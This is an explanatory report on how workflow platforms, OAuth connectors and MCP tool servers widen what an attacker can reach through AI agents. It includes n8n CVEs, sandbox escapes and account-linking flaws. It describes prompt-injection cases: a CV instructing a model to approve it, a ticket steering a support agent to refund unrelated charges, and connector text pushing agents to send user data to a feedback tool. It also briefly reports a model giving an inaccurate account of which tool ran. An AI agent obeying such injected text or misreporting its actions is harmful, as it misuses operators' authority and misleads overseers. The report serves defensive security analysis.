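# Workflow platforms, connectors and tool servers as an attack surface for AI agents

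## How agents act through workflow platforms, connectors and tool servers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software and chooses actions, such as reading an email or updating a database. The model produces only text, which other programs turn into actions on outside services. These programs need permission to act on those services, and they form a layer between the agent and the services with three main parts. A workflow platform, such as n8n, Langflow or Zapier, runs a chain of steps across several services when something triggers it. A connector is a stored link to one outside service, with permission to act there for a user or a company. A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, such as looking up a customer by email address.

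All three depend on secrets, such as API keys, passwords and tokens, that grant access to whoever holds them. An intruder who takes over part of the middle layer can therefore act in the services behind it, often more widely than the agent did. Much of the public record of weaknesses in this software consists of CVEs, which are public identifiers for individual software vulnerabilities. Many come with a CVSS score that rates severity from 0 to 10. The published score usually rates the flaw by itself. It cannot account for which secrets a particular company keeps on the affected machine, though these greatly affect the damage.

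### Where the secrets sit

In n8n, a workflow is a graph of nodes, each of which does one job, such as waiting for an event, calling a model, checking a condition or sending a message. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a public template that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, has a model sort new messages into categories such as billing or high priority, and saves a suggested reply as a draft. The workflow runs unattended, so the platform needs the mailbox's credentials available at all times. It stores such credentials in its database, encrypted with a key. According to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, n8n generates this key on first launch and saves it in its settings folder.

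Connectors commonly get their permission through OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines it as a way for a third-party application to obtain limited access to a service, either for a user or on its own behalf. The user approves a list of permissions (scopes), and the service issues tokens to the application, which never needs the user's password. Access tokens expire, but a refresh token lets the application obtain new ones without asking the user again, so a thief would usually rather have the refresh token. A service can partly defend against this theft by replacing the refresh token at every use. If someone later presents an old one, the service can infer that a copy exists and revoke all the related tokens, as *Refresh Tokens*, an online guide to OAuth, describes. The user can also revoke the application's access at any time, but someone first has to notice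 that something is wrong.

Tool servers usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard by which AI applications find and call tools. MCP replaces the separate connectors that developers had been maintaining for each data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The MCP project lists Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the applications that support it. Its main software kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

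The application that runs the agent, called the host, opens a separate client for each tool server. A server may run on the same machine or remotely. In a typical call, the host gives the model a list of tools, the model picks one and fills in its arguments, and the client sends the request to the server. The server does the work and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's context. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolates the servers from each other, but the model still reads what all of them return, so text from one server can influence a call to another.

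Where a tool server's secrets are kept depends on how its operator runs it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A remote server that supports it should follow OAuth and must refuse any token that is not specifically for that server. A local server takes its credentials from its environment, the settings the machine passes to the program when it starts. Often the server also needs a secret for the service behind it. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy server that acts as a single OAuth client towards an outside service, whichever program is calling. It also forbids a server from accepting a caller's token for another service and passing it along. That rule stops tokens from working where nobody meant them to, but it leaves the proxy with its own credential to protect. Attackers may also steal tokens from the client's storage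 or the server's caches and logs, according to the protocol's *Security Considerations*. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) warns against picturing a deployment as a simple exchange between a user and an application, since hosts, clients and servers may belong to different organisations.

### Misuse without a break-in

An attacker can use prompt injection to misuse this software without breaking into it. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C argues that this problem goes deeper than SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as a command.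 Programmers can make a database keep data and instructions separate, but a model only predicts the next token of a single text, so there may never be a complete fix.

The same post recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

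Hardy's solution to the compiler problem was to require whoever names a file to also supply the right to write to it. David C doubts that anything comparable exists for language models and would rather limit what the tools can do. One rule David C finds attractive is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule is demanding because a support agent that reads complaints from strangers would lose the power to issue refunds, which is a large part of its job.

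### A support agent with four secrets

In an invented example, an online shop's support agent reads a ticket, looks up the customer, issues a refund and posts a message in the staff chat. The agent runs inside a workflow platform, on a model the shop hosts itself, and relies on four stored secrets. All the numbers below are also invented.

| Secret | Holder | Scope | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
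| Helpdesk token | Workflow platform | Read and answer 2,000 tickets | Access token 1 hour, refresh token 30 days |
| Customer database password | Tool server | Read and edit 10,000 customer records | 90 days, when the shop changes it |
| Payment key | Tool server | Read and refund 5,000 charges | No expiry |
| Chat token | Workflow platform | Read and post in 50 channels | Access token 1 hour, refresh token 30 days |

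The helpdesk and chat tokens belong to OAuth connectors on the platform. The tool server is on the shop's internal network. MCP leaves authorization optional, so the shop has not set any up. Any program that can reach the server can therefore call its two functions, one that looks up a customer and one that refunds a charge.

Suppose a customer writes that the shop has charged her twice. The workflow platform fetches the ticket with the helpdesk token and sends the text to the model. The model generates a request for the customer's record. The platform passes this request to the tool server, which logs in with the database password and returns the record, including her recent charges. The model then generates a request to refund the duplicate charge, and the tool server sends it to the payment company with the payment key. Finally, the model writes a message for the billing channel, and the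 platform posts it with the chat token.

So the platform holds the secrets for reading the ticket and posting the message, and the tool server holds those for the lookup and the refund. The model holds none of these secrets, but it triggers the use of all four.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of a component is the set of (resource, operation) pairs that someone controlling it can reach with the secrets it can use, together with how long each secret stays valid. These secrets include those the component stores and those another program will use at its request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the closest published definition. It defines "effective authority" as the (resource, operation) pairs that an agent can cause at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach. The definition here covers any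 component and adds the lifetime of the secrets.

For the support agent, each ticket, customer record, charge or channel counts as one resource. The customer's request needed four pairs of action and resource: read one ticket, read one customer record, refund one charge and post in one channel. But the agent can read any ticket by its number, look up any customer, refund any charge and post in any channel.

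| Component under hostile control | What it can reach | Pairs | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, through prompt injection | The agent's four functions | 17,050 | While the run lasts |
| Workflow platform | Full scope of the helpdesk and chat tokens, plus the tool server's two functions | 19,100 | Up to 30 days with copied refresh tokens; the functions only while the intruder can reach the tool server |
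| Tool server | Full scope of the database password and payment key | 30,000 | Up to 90 days for the password, no limit for the key |

An intruder with all four secrets would reach 34,100 pairs. The tool server has the largest radius of the three components because its secrets permit more than its functions do. For example, the lookup function only reads customer records, but the password it uses also allows edits.

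An agent can have far more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of broad access token. The token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and these tools work on every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of their permissions.

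Counting pairs wrongly treats reading a chat channel as equal to refunding a charge. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) instead gives each reachable service a weight and adds up the weights. Pairs can be weighted the same way. If a refund weighs 100 and everything else weighs 1 (these numbers are also invented), the agent scores 512,050, the platform 514,100 and the tool server 525,000. These scores are nearly equal because all three can refund every charge. The paper also multiplies each total by the probability that an attacker compromises that point, and concludes that the most likely targets should control little of value. In the shop, the most likely target is probably the agent, since it constantly reads messages from strangers.

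Instructions to the agent do not change any of these figures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that warnings in prompts remove none of an agent's capabilities. If the shop told its agent to refund only duplicate charges, the agent would still be able to refund all 5,000 charges.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the blast radius never grows along a chain of delegation if each party passes on no more scope and budget than it has. That condition fails for many tool servers, including the shop's. An administrator gave the server its password and payment key, so it reaches 30,000 pairs, while the agent that calls it reaches 17,050.

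A stolen helpdesk refresh token lasts 720 times as long as a stolen access token, which matters a great deal if the thief wants to keep reading new tickets, but much less for a single bulk copy. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose short leases on an agent's extra permissions, concede that such limits bound exposure rather than harm, because a disclosure can happen in seconds. The lifetime column also separates secrets an intruder can copy from those an intruder can only use. An intruder on the workflow platform can copy the chat token and use it elsewhere, but can use the payment key only through the tool server. Vault designs try to keep more secrets from being copied, though an intruder may still be able to use them.

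### How people build workflows in n8n

The shop is a made-up example, but its design resembles workflows that people publish. Tang and colleagues collected public n8n templates that contain at least one language-model component and some working logic. After removing duplicates, they had 6,003 workflows with 104,743 executable nodes. They analysed the workflow files without running the workflows.

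The researchers counted 8,849 groupings of a model or other AI component with its accessories in the sample, and most include no tools. The most common grouping, at 37%, is a chat model alone. Three of the named patterns include a tool, and these account for 1,712 groupings, or 19%. About 15% of the groupings fall outside the named patterns, so the true share with tools is between 19% and 34%. The files also contain 2,916 links that attach tools to an MCP server node, so one n8n installation can be both a workflow platform and a tool server.

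A model without tools of its own can still affect outside services, because the workflow may pass its output to a later step that acts. In 4,101 workflows (68%), the researchers found a path from a model's output to an external action, such as an email or a database write, with no human approval on the way. In 1,592 of these, they found no intermediate check of any kind. Only 167 workflows (2.8%) had a human approval step before an action. That count may be too high, because a workflow qualified if even one of its paths went through an approval. The researchers may also have missed some approvals, because they recognised them only by explicit signs in the file and followed each path for at most six steps.

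Tang and colleagues say that this is evidence about how workflows are designed. Public templates may lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and many production workflows stay private. The files do not show what a model produced or how the outside services responded, and they do not include private credentials. A file can show that a refund step exists and which model feeds it, but not the scope or lifetime of the credential behind that step, so nobody could work out from the file alone how much damage a compromise could do.

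## Design analysis: how a compromised middle layer changes what an agent does

The blast radius measures only how much an intruder can reach. Security researchers use design analysis to work out how an ordinary request turns into harm. They assume that one part of a system is hostile and trace the consequences through the rest. They can prove this way that a harm is possible, but they cannot tell how often it happens, because that depends on how many attackers try and how many installations have the weakness.

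### Five routes from a request to harm

In the shop, a customer's complaint about a double charge could lead to harm in five ways. The table lists the evidence each would leave with the people involved, the agent and the outside service.

| Route | Staff and customer | Agent's context | Outside service's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The layer performs a different action | A normal confirmation, but no money for the customer | The correct request and a false report of success | A valid refund of the wrong charge |
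| The layer returns false data or hidden instructions | A refund that the customer's record seems to justify | The false record or the added instruction | A valid refund of the charge the agent named |
| An intruder takes the stored secrets | Nothing at first | Nothing | Valid requests, perhaps from an unfamiliar address or in unusual numbers |
| Outside text leads the agent to misuse a sound connector | Whatever message the agent posts | A ticket with an instruction in it | A valid refund, requested by the usual server |
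| An altered workflow keeps running | Normal service | An ordinary ticket | The usual ticket reads, with no trace of the copies made afterwards |

Suppose an intruder controls the tool server. The model requests a refund of the duplicate charge, but the server refunds something the intruder bought and reports success. The model then posts in the billing channel that the customer has her money back. An intruder on the workflow platform could get the same result by changing the charge number before the request reaches the tool server. A human approval step might not help, because the person would approve the correct refund and the server would then make a different one. The shop would find out when the customer complained again, or when someone compared the agent's requests with the payment company's records.

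That comparison needs a log of the requests, because a model's own account of them can be wrong. *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum by a team building its own agent software, describes a model whose output stated that the software had run a different tool from the one the model had requested. The team investigated and concluded that the model had requested the tool that ran.

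An agent can also send a call through the wrong connector when there is no intruder. A developer posting as AldiPower reported such a case in *Security* (2026), on the same forum. ChatGPT had two connectors to one tool server. It used one to start an action that needed the user's confirmation, then made the follow-up call through the other. The follow-up carried a one-time confirmation code from the first connector, although the server treated the two as separate clients. According to this single report, the user could not have noticed the switch from the conversation.

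If the compromised server returns false data, the model's own request becomes harmful. The server might add a fake duplicate charge to an accomplice's record, and the agent would request a refund just as it does for real duplicates. The agent's requests would match the payment company's log, so to find the fraud, someone would have to check the record the agent received against a source the intruder doesn't control.

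*SandTrap* (Ahmadpanah, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) identifies a similar weakness in a published workflow for Node-RED, an open-source workflow platform. The workflow, an example for a water utility, stores the levels of two tanks where other installed components can change them. A malicious component could alter a level so that a pump never started or never stopped, even though the pump's control logic was correct.

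Hidden instructions work in a similar way. The server could return a customer record with an added instruction to post other customers' details in a chat channel. Some products also give connectors an official place for instructions. According to PromptArmor's *claude and gpt connectors change every 9 minutes*, ChatGPT has a field that lets a connector write into the model's context. Most connectors use it to explain their tools. Aleph's connector uses it to instruct agents to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete, and that feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, if these instructions change as often as it reports, a company that reviews a connector only at installation will soon be relying on instructions that nobody there has read.

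An intruder who copies the stored secrets can use them without the agent. With the shop's helpdesk token, the intruder could read all 2,000 tickets from another machine while the agent was idle. Approval steps in the workflow and warnings in the prompt would have no effect, since the workflow never runs. Thieves did this in 2025 to companies that had connected the sales-chat product Drift to their other systems. The outside service has the best chance of detecting the intrusion, provided it records where requests come from and someone checks those records.

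Outside text can cause harm even when all the software works as designed. A customer could write a ticket that tells the agent to refund several unrelated charges. *Comment and Control* (2026) and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) both point out that workflow agents are especially exposed to such prompt injection because they read text from strangers while holding tools that act on other services. Patching the platform or replacing its secrets would not remove the problem. A human approval step could help if the reviewer saw both the ticket and the proposed refunds.

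In the last route, an intruder changes the workflow itself. With a few minutes of edit access, the intruder could add a step that emails a copy of every new ticket to an outside address. The customer would still get her refund. Even if the shop later replaced every secret, including the helpdesk token, the copying could continue because the platform would use the new token in the altered workflow. To stop it, someone would have to read the workflow and remove the added step.

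Whoever supplied the automation may also change it. When Ahmadpanah and colleagues studied IFTTT, a consumer automation platform, it did not notify users when the maker of an installed app updated it. Ordinary users also couldn't inspect the app's code, so an app could be harmless at installation and malicious later. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers could have used a single phishing link to create malicious agents. The victim would then have had to discover a new automation rather than a change to an existing one.

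### Tokens that allow more than the platform does

In all five cases the outside service accepts the requests because it checks only the secret, not the purpose of the request. Researchers studied this problem on trigger-action platforms such as IFTTT and Zapier before language-model agents were common. Users write rules of the form "if this happens, do that", and the platform holds the OAuth tokens needed to carry them out.

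*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) briefly surveyed seven trigger-action platforms and examined IFTTT in more depth. IFTTT then had 11 million users and ran about a billion rules a month. The researchers worked out what an intruder would gain by compromising it, but did not break into it themselves. Because these platforms keep every user's tokens in one logical system, a single compromise would expose them all.

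The tokens also allowed actions that IFTTT did not offer. IFTTT had no option to delete files from Google Drive, which the researchers attribute to the risk of data loss, but a token they tested with the same permissions as IFTTT's could delete them. With another such token, they reprogrammed an internet-connected circuit board. A third service, a home security system, had no permission levels, so IFTTT's token for arming the alarm could also stop the cameras recording. Similarly, the shop's database password allows more than the lookup function does.

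Fernandes and colleagues found excess permissions in every token they examined, though they looked only at services with interfaces open to developers and did not aim to be exhaustive. They trace the excess to two causes. First, services often offer only broad permissions, designed for many kinds of application. Second, platforms request enough permission for every rule the user might write later, so that they can ask for approval once per service instead of once per rule.

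Fernandes and colleagues argue that making tokens expire quickly helps only if someone detects the intrusion. The platform keeps renewing its tokens until then, so the intruder has access for as long as it takes news of the compromise to reach the outside services, plus one renewal interval. Suppose the shop notices an intrusion after three days and tells the helpdesk company at once. With one-hour access tokens, the intruder has had access for up to 73 hours, only one of which is due to the token's lifetime. The shop must also send the warning through a channel other than the compromised platform.

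The researchers' own design moves the checks to the outside services. The user's phone keeps the broad token and uses it to obtain narrow ones, each valid for a single function with set parameters. The platform receives only these narrow tokens. Before a service acts, it also requires signed proof that the triggering event happened recently, and the signature reveals any tampering with the event's data. For the rule "if there is smoke, turn off the oven", an attacker who stole the oven token could turn off the oven only when there had just been smoke. In tests, the design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and cut throughput by 2.5%. The larger drawback is that every connected service has to adopt the checks. The design also does not stop a compromised platform from reading the data that passes through it.

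This scheme would help protect the shop against stolen secrets. A thief with a narrow refund token could not use it to edit customer records, and would need proof of a recent ticket to issue a refund. But the scheme suits a support agent less well than an oven, because the oven rule fixes the action in advance, while the agent chooses which charge to refund after reading the ticket. The payment company could verify that a ticket had arrived, but not that it justified the refund. If an attacker put instructions in a ticket, the proof would still be valid because the ticket is a genuine trigger.

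*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) applies a related idea to agents by placing policy checks at both ends of a call. One checks the outgoing request against the application's policy, and the other checks the incoming request against the provider's. These checks could cap the size of a refund or limit refunds to the customer who wrote the ticket, but someone still has to write a policy that separates good refunds from bad ones.

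Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues (2020) built *Walnut*, a platform that mimics IFTTT while keeping users' data confidential and ensuring that the computation is correct. Fernandes and colleagues had not protected confidentiality.

### Isolation between users' code

Many platforms run small programs written by users or outside developers. IFTTT calls this filter code, and a typical use is to skip an action at certain hours. Zapier has code steps, and Node-RED lets people install components from a public catalogue. Ahmadpanah and colleagues found ways for a malicious program on each of the three platforms to access data belonging to other workflows.

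IFTTT ran filter code from many users in the same process, which could stay alive for up to 30 minutes. Reusing a process uses fewer resources than starting a new one for each user, but it means only the restrictions on the code stop one user's code from reading another user's data. The researchers got past those restrictions, so an attacker could have collected data passing through other people's apps, even if the victims had installed nothing malicious. The researchers confirmed this with mock data on a copy of IFTTT's function, so they exposed no real user.

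IFTTT fixed the flaw within days, but the researchers found a way around the fix. IFTTT then put the code in a stricter sandbox, an environment meant to contain untrusted programs. The researchers could still alter the time values that other users' apps relied on, and so control whether those apps acted. Ahmadpanah and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is fundamental to running outside code on such platforms. Three rounds on one product are decent evidence that patching individual escapes is not enough.

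Zapier isolated users from each other, but it sometimes ran several of one user's workflows in the same process. In a test on the researchers' own account, a workflow with no access to Dropbox obtained files that another workflow was handling. Zapier traced the behaviour to a caching bug. If the shop's platform had this flaw, a workflow that only posts birthday greetings could read the support agent's tickets. The damage a piece of code can do then depends on what else runs in the same process, which its permissions don't show.

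Node-RED is usually installed by one user on their own machine, and its components run with few restrictions, so a malicious component can take over the whole platform. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers classified 408 component definitions from the 100 most popular packages by the sensitive data they read and the sensitive actions they take. They concluded that privacy violations may occur in 70.40% of workflows and integrity violations, such as altered data, in 76.46%. These figures describe what a malicious developer could do, not violations the researchers observed. The researchers did not estimate how many components were malicious.

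Their remedy, SandTrap, is a monitor that surrounds outside code and checks each exchange with the rest of the platform. A policy can block a program from using whole software libraries, limit it to certain functions, or restrict the values it passes to them. Restricting values matters most for a component that sends email, because it needs permission to send, but a policy can prevent it from adding a second recipient. Later work, described on the university page *Trigger-Action Platforms*, combines such sandboxes with protected hardware to defend against an attacker who controls the cloud machine as well.

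### Linking many apps through one platform

The work on tokens and isolation assumes that a platform links each user to the right account. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on integration platforms, which include workflow platforms, virtual assistants and smart-home systems, and found that many of them could link a user to the wrong account.

In the usual OAuth arrangement, a well-known, trustworthy company such as Google issues tokens to many smaller applications, which may be untrustworthy. An integration platform instead receives the tokens, and each app in its marketplace specifies the server that issues them. Anyone may be able to register an app, so the platform deals with issuers it has no reason to trust.

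When a user links an account, the platform sends them to the app's server to approve access. Their browser comes back with a short-lived code, which the platform exchanges for a lasting token. The code does not show which app issued it, so the platform has to keep track of this itself. Some platforms go by the app the user started linking, and others by the return address where the code arrived. Normally both point to the same app, but a malicious app can make them differ, and a platform that checks only one will then confuse the two apps.

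The consequences depend on whether the platform checks the starting app or the return address. A platform that relies on the starting app may send the code for a victim's account to the malicious app. The attacker can then use the code to link the victim's account to the attacker's own profile on the platform. This often amounts to taking over the account, since platforms usually ask for very broad permissions. A platform that relies on the return address may instead link the victim's profile to the attacker's account. If this happened to the shop's chat connector, the agent would post its billing messages in the attacker's workspace and receive a normal success report each time.

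Luo and colleagues gathered 24 platforms and excluded six whose marketplaces were closed to outside developers. Sixteen of the remaining 18 had one of the two flaws.

| Type of platform | Tested | Affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow automation | 6 | 4 |
| Virtual assistants | 8 | 8 |
| Smart homes | 4 | 4 |

Eleven of the 18 platforms could give an attacker access to a victim's account, and five could link a victim to the attacker's account. Zapier and IFTTT were the two platforms without these flaws. On nine of the 18, the attack needed only one click on a prepared link, and the attacker did not have to get an app into the marketplace first. One of these nine was Microsoft Power Automate, whose flaw received a CVE with a severity score of 9.6. Victims did not need a Power Automate account if they were signed in to Microsoft in the browser. The researchers also read the code of four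 open-source workflow platforms, including n8n, and found that all four lacked the defence.

The researchers demonstrated the flaws on live products, which is stronger evidence than a design argument alone. They used their own test accounts and apps, so the result doesn't show whether criminals ever used the method. The sample consists of prominent platforms, and the rate of 16 in 18 may not hold for smaller ones.

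The proposed fix gives every app a unique identifier and includes it in both the platform's record of the user's chosen app and the return address. The platform compares the two before it exchanges the code and stops if they differ. Zapier and IFTTT already did something similar. PKCE, a common OAuth protection that ties a code to the request that produced it, does not stop these attacks. Some platforms can apply the fix with a small change to their own code, but those that used one return address for all apps need every app developer to register a new one, which can take a long time. By November 2024, nine of the 16 affected platforms had patched the problem. Six applied the full fix, and three added a consent screen, which protects users only if they recognise and refuse the malicious app.

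The same group (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then studied newer software, including services built for AI agents, in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*. They found 40 vendors that did not properly check whether the person who finishes linking an account is the person who started. A victim who followed an attacker's link could therefore connect their account to the attacker's profile.

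Eight of the vendors run token vaults, which obtain and hold OAuth tokens for many client companies. These vaults could also confuse one client's connectors with another's, so a vault can store tokens securely and still attach a new one to the wrong account. An attacker didn't need an open marketplace to exploit this, since any developer could sign up as a client and add a connector. Amazon fixed both this problem and the earlier one in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The researchers say others, including Microsoft and Arcade.dev, also adopted their countermeasures.

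OAuth's security guidance is changing too. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists agentic AI services among the software at risk. Two of its authors belong to Luo's group. In most cases, the draft would require the program that collects the tokens to give each set of tools its own return address and to abandon the process if the address does not match the user's choice. A vault that serves several companies would also have to track which company each link belongs to. The July 2026 version expires on 7 January 2027.

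## Published vulnerabilities in workflow platforms

Besides the account-linking problem that Luo and colleagues found, n8n has had many flaws in its own code. Many companies run it on their own servers and have to install each fix themselves. The most serious flaws let an attacker read files or run commands on the server, which is especially dangerous because of where n8n stores its secrets.

### The key beside the database

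n8n encrypts the credentials in its database, so a thief who has only a copy of the database cannot read them. But n8n has to decrypt a credential whenever a workflow uses it, so the running program needs the key too. In local installations, the database and the file containing the key are both on the server's own disk, according to Attias's *Ni8mare* (2026). An administrator can supply the key through the program's environment instead, but code running inside n8n can read that as well.

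Anyone who can run commands as n8n can therefore get both the encrypted credentials and the key. *n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Pillar did this on a self-hosted installation and could then decrypt everything in the database, including cloud keys, database passwords and OAuth secrets. The intruder gets the same access whichever workflow they start from. Moving the database to another machine would not help much, because n8n would still need the database password and the intruder could get that too.

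If the shop's platform were n8n, an intruder who could run commands there would get the helpdesk and chat tokens, but the customer database password and the payment key would be safer on the tool server. If the shop had instead built the lookup and the refund directly in n8n, which is simpler, all four secrets would be in one database beside the key that decrypts them, and the intruder would reach 34,100 pairs instead of 19,100.

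Upgrading n8n fixes the vulnerability but does not revoke secrets an intruder has already copied. Changing the encryption key does not revoke them either, because the intruder has the decrypted values. The shop would have to replace each secret at the service that issued it. Pillar recommends replacing the encryption key and all stored credentials on any server that ran an affected version.

### Public forms that exposed the server

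n8n lets companies publish web forms that start a workflow, for example so that job applicants can upload their CVs. From version 1.65.0 until the fix in 1.121.0, n8n did not check that a file named in a submission was one the visitor had actually uploaded. A visitor without an account could therefore make a workflow process a file from the server's own disk. This flaw, CVE-2026-21858, has the maximum severity score of 10.

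n8n's advisory, whose wording GitLab's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026) repeats, describes a way to access files through certain form-based workflows. It adds that further compromise may follow, depending on the configuration. Attias works for Cyera, the company that found the flaw, and describes it as a full takeover. He estimates that it affected 100,000 servers, while Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 26,512 exposed hosts with a vulnerable version.

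The two descriptions differ because the flaw by itself only lets an attacker read files. In a local installation, those files include the user records and the encryption key. n8n used the same key to sign the cookies that keep users logged in, so Attias could use the files to log in as an administrator. Administrators can run commands on the server through n8n's ordinary features.

This takeover works only if the attacker can reach a form that accepts files and the workflow somehow returns their contents. In Attias's demonstration, the form added documents to a company knowledge base that users could question through a chat window. A form that only stores CVs for the personnel department might reveal nothing. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026), an outside analysis, concludes that the flaw allows remote code execution (running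 one's own commands on the server) in some cases.

Cyera's account still fits the severity score better than n8n's does. The score includes a high impact on integrity, meaning unauthorised changes, which reading a file would not cause. An administrator who read only n8n's description could easily have underestimated the problem.

Cyera reported CVE-2026-21858 on 9 November 2025, and n8n released a fix nine days later. The public advisory appeared on 7 January 2026. Companies therefore had 50 days to upgrade before attackers could read about the flaw, but without an advisory they had no particular reason to hurry. According to Rapid7, an outside researcher published working attack code on the same day as the advisory. The code combined this flaw with CVE-2025-68613, an older one that normally requires an account. On a server with both flaws, an attacker without an account could start from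 a public form and end up running commands.

n8n's forms had another serious flaw, CVE-2026-27493, which became public in February 2026 with a score of 9.5. In forms with several steps that repeated a visitor's answer back, n8n could evaluate part of that answer as code. Again the visitor needed no account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Zero-Click Flaw in n8n Allows Full Server Compromise* gives the fixed versions as 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw had a complete repair: evaluating the text only once.

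### Escapes from the sandbox

Users can put short pieces of JavaScript, called expressions, into the fields of an n8n workflow, for instance to lowercase an email address. These expressions run on the server, and n8n first inspects and rewrites each one to keep it inside a sandbox. CVE-2025-68613 allowed anyone with permission to edit workflows to bypass these checks and run commands on the server. n8n patched it in December 2025. Rapid7 gives the first fixed version as 1.20.4, which looks like a misprint for 1.120.4.

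The patch was incomplete. In February 2026 n8n published CVE-2026-25049, which covers other ways to bypass the same checks, and fixed them in versions 1.123.17 and 2.5.2. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, as many as ten researchers were credited with finding it. One of them, Fatih Çelik, had also reported the original flaw. He argued that the two could count as a single vulnerability, since the later one only bypasses the earlier fix.

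Pillar's researchers reported an escape on 21 December, and n8n deployed a fix on 23 December. The researchers found a way around it the next day. The fix had blocked one way of writing a forbidden operation, but JavaScript has several others with the same effect. n8n released version 2.4.0 in January with a broader fix that Pillar had helped to write.

Cohen lists Pillar's findings under CVE-2026-25049 and recommends version 2.4.0 or later. But n8n lists versions up to 2.5.2 as affected by that CVE, presumably because it also covers flaws that other researchers found. A company that upgraded only to 2.4.0 would have fixed Pillar's two flaws but would still have a critical one.

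The account requirement also offers limited protection. SecureLayer7, another company that found the flaw, pointed out that a user could build a malicious workflow with a public web address, which anyone on the internet could then trigger.

Pillar's first escape also worked on n8n Cloud, n8n's hosted service. The researchers found internal services there, including one that manages secrets, and warned that a malicious customer might be able to reach other customers' data. They do not report reaching such data themselves. n8n had already blocked some of the usual routes, and it replaced its own secrets when it deployed the first fix.

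Other escapes followed.

| Flaw | Sandbox | Score | First fixed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-68668 | Python code | 9.9 | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-25115 | Python code | 9.4 | 2.4.8 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | Expressions | 9.4 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-86083 | Expressions | 7.7 | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

Exploiting any of the four required an account. SC Media's *Two n8n sandbox escape vulnerabilities allow RCE* covers two more, which the security company JFrog found. One of them, CVE-2026-1470, is in the expression engine and has a score of 9.9.

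Cohen concludes that filtering code will always leave gaps, and recommends isolating the program that runs it. Ahmadpanah and colleagues reached much the same view after three rounds of escapes from IFTTT. CVE-2026-86083, from September 2026, offers slight support for this view. According to its record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, the flaw is in n8n's "legacy" expression engine and did not affect a second engine. But this is only one flaw, and the second engine may have others.

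### Flaws in individual nodes

n8n's nodes contain a lot of code for reading files, calling other programs and handling data, and much of it runs with the same access as n8n itself. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN345* (2026) reproduces four advisories that n8n published on 25 March 2026. Two concern critical flaws in nodes, each with a score of 9.4.

n8n's Merge node can use SQL, a database language, to combine data. The library it uses for this can also read files from the server's disk, and n8n had not restricted it enough. In the GSuiteAdmin node, which administers Google accounts, n8n did not properly check the names of settings that users supplied. Users could therefore alter basic objects that the whole program shares, an error known as prototype pollution. Both flaws could lead to remote code execution, and n8n fixed them in versions 1.123.27, 2.13.3 and 2.14.1.

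An attacker needed permission to create or edit workflows, which the default member role included, according to Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* (2026). A company was exposed even if none of its workflows contained a Merge node, because any user with this permission could add one. The advisory adds that some agents create workflows through n8n's API. These agents have the access the flaws require, so a stranger could use that access through prompt injection. The shop's agent only runs inside a workflow and cannot edit one.

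n8n has had to repair some nodes repeatedly.

| Node | CVE | First fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge | CVE-2026-25056 | 2.4.0 |
| Merge | CVE-2026-33660 | 2.13.3 |
| XML | CVE-2026-33696 (shared with GSuiteAdmin) | 2.13.3 |
| XML | CVE-2026-42232 | 2.17.4 |
| XML | CVE-2026-44791 | 2.20.7 |
| Git | CVE-2025-62726 | 1.113.0 |
| Git | CVE-2026-25053 | 2.5.0 |
| Git | CVE-2026-44790 | 2.20.7 |
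| Git | CVE-2026-86995 | 2.37.7 |

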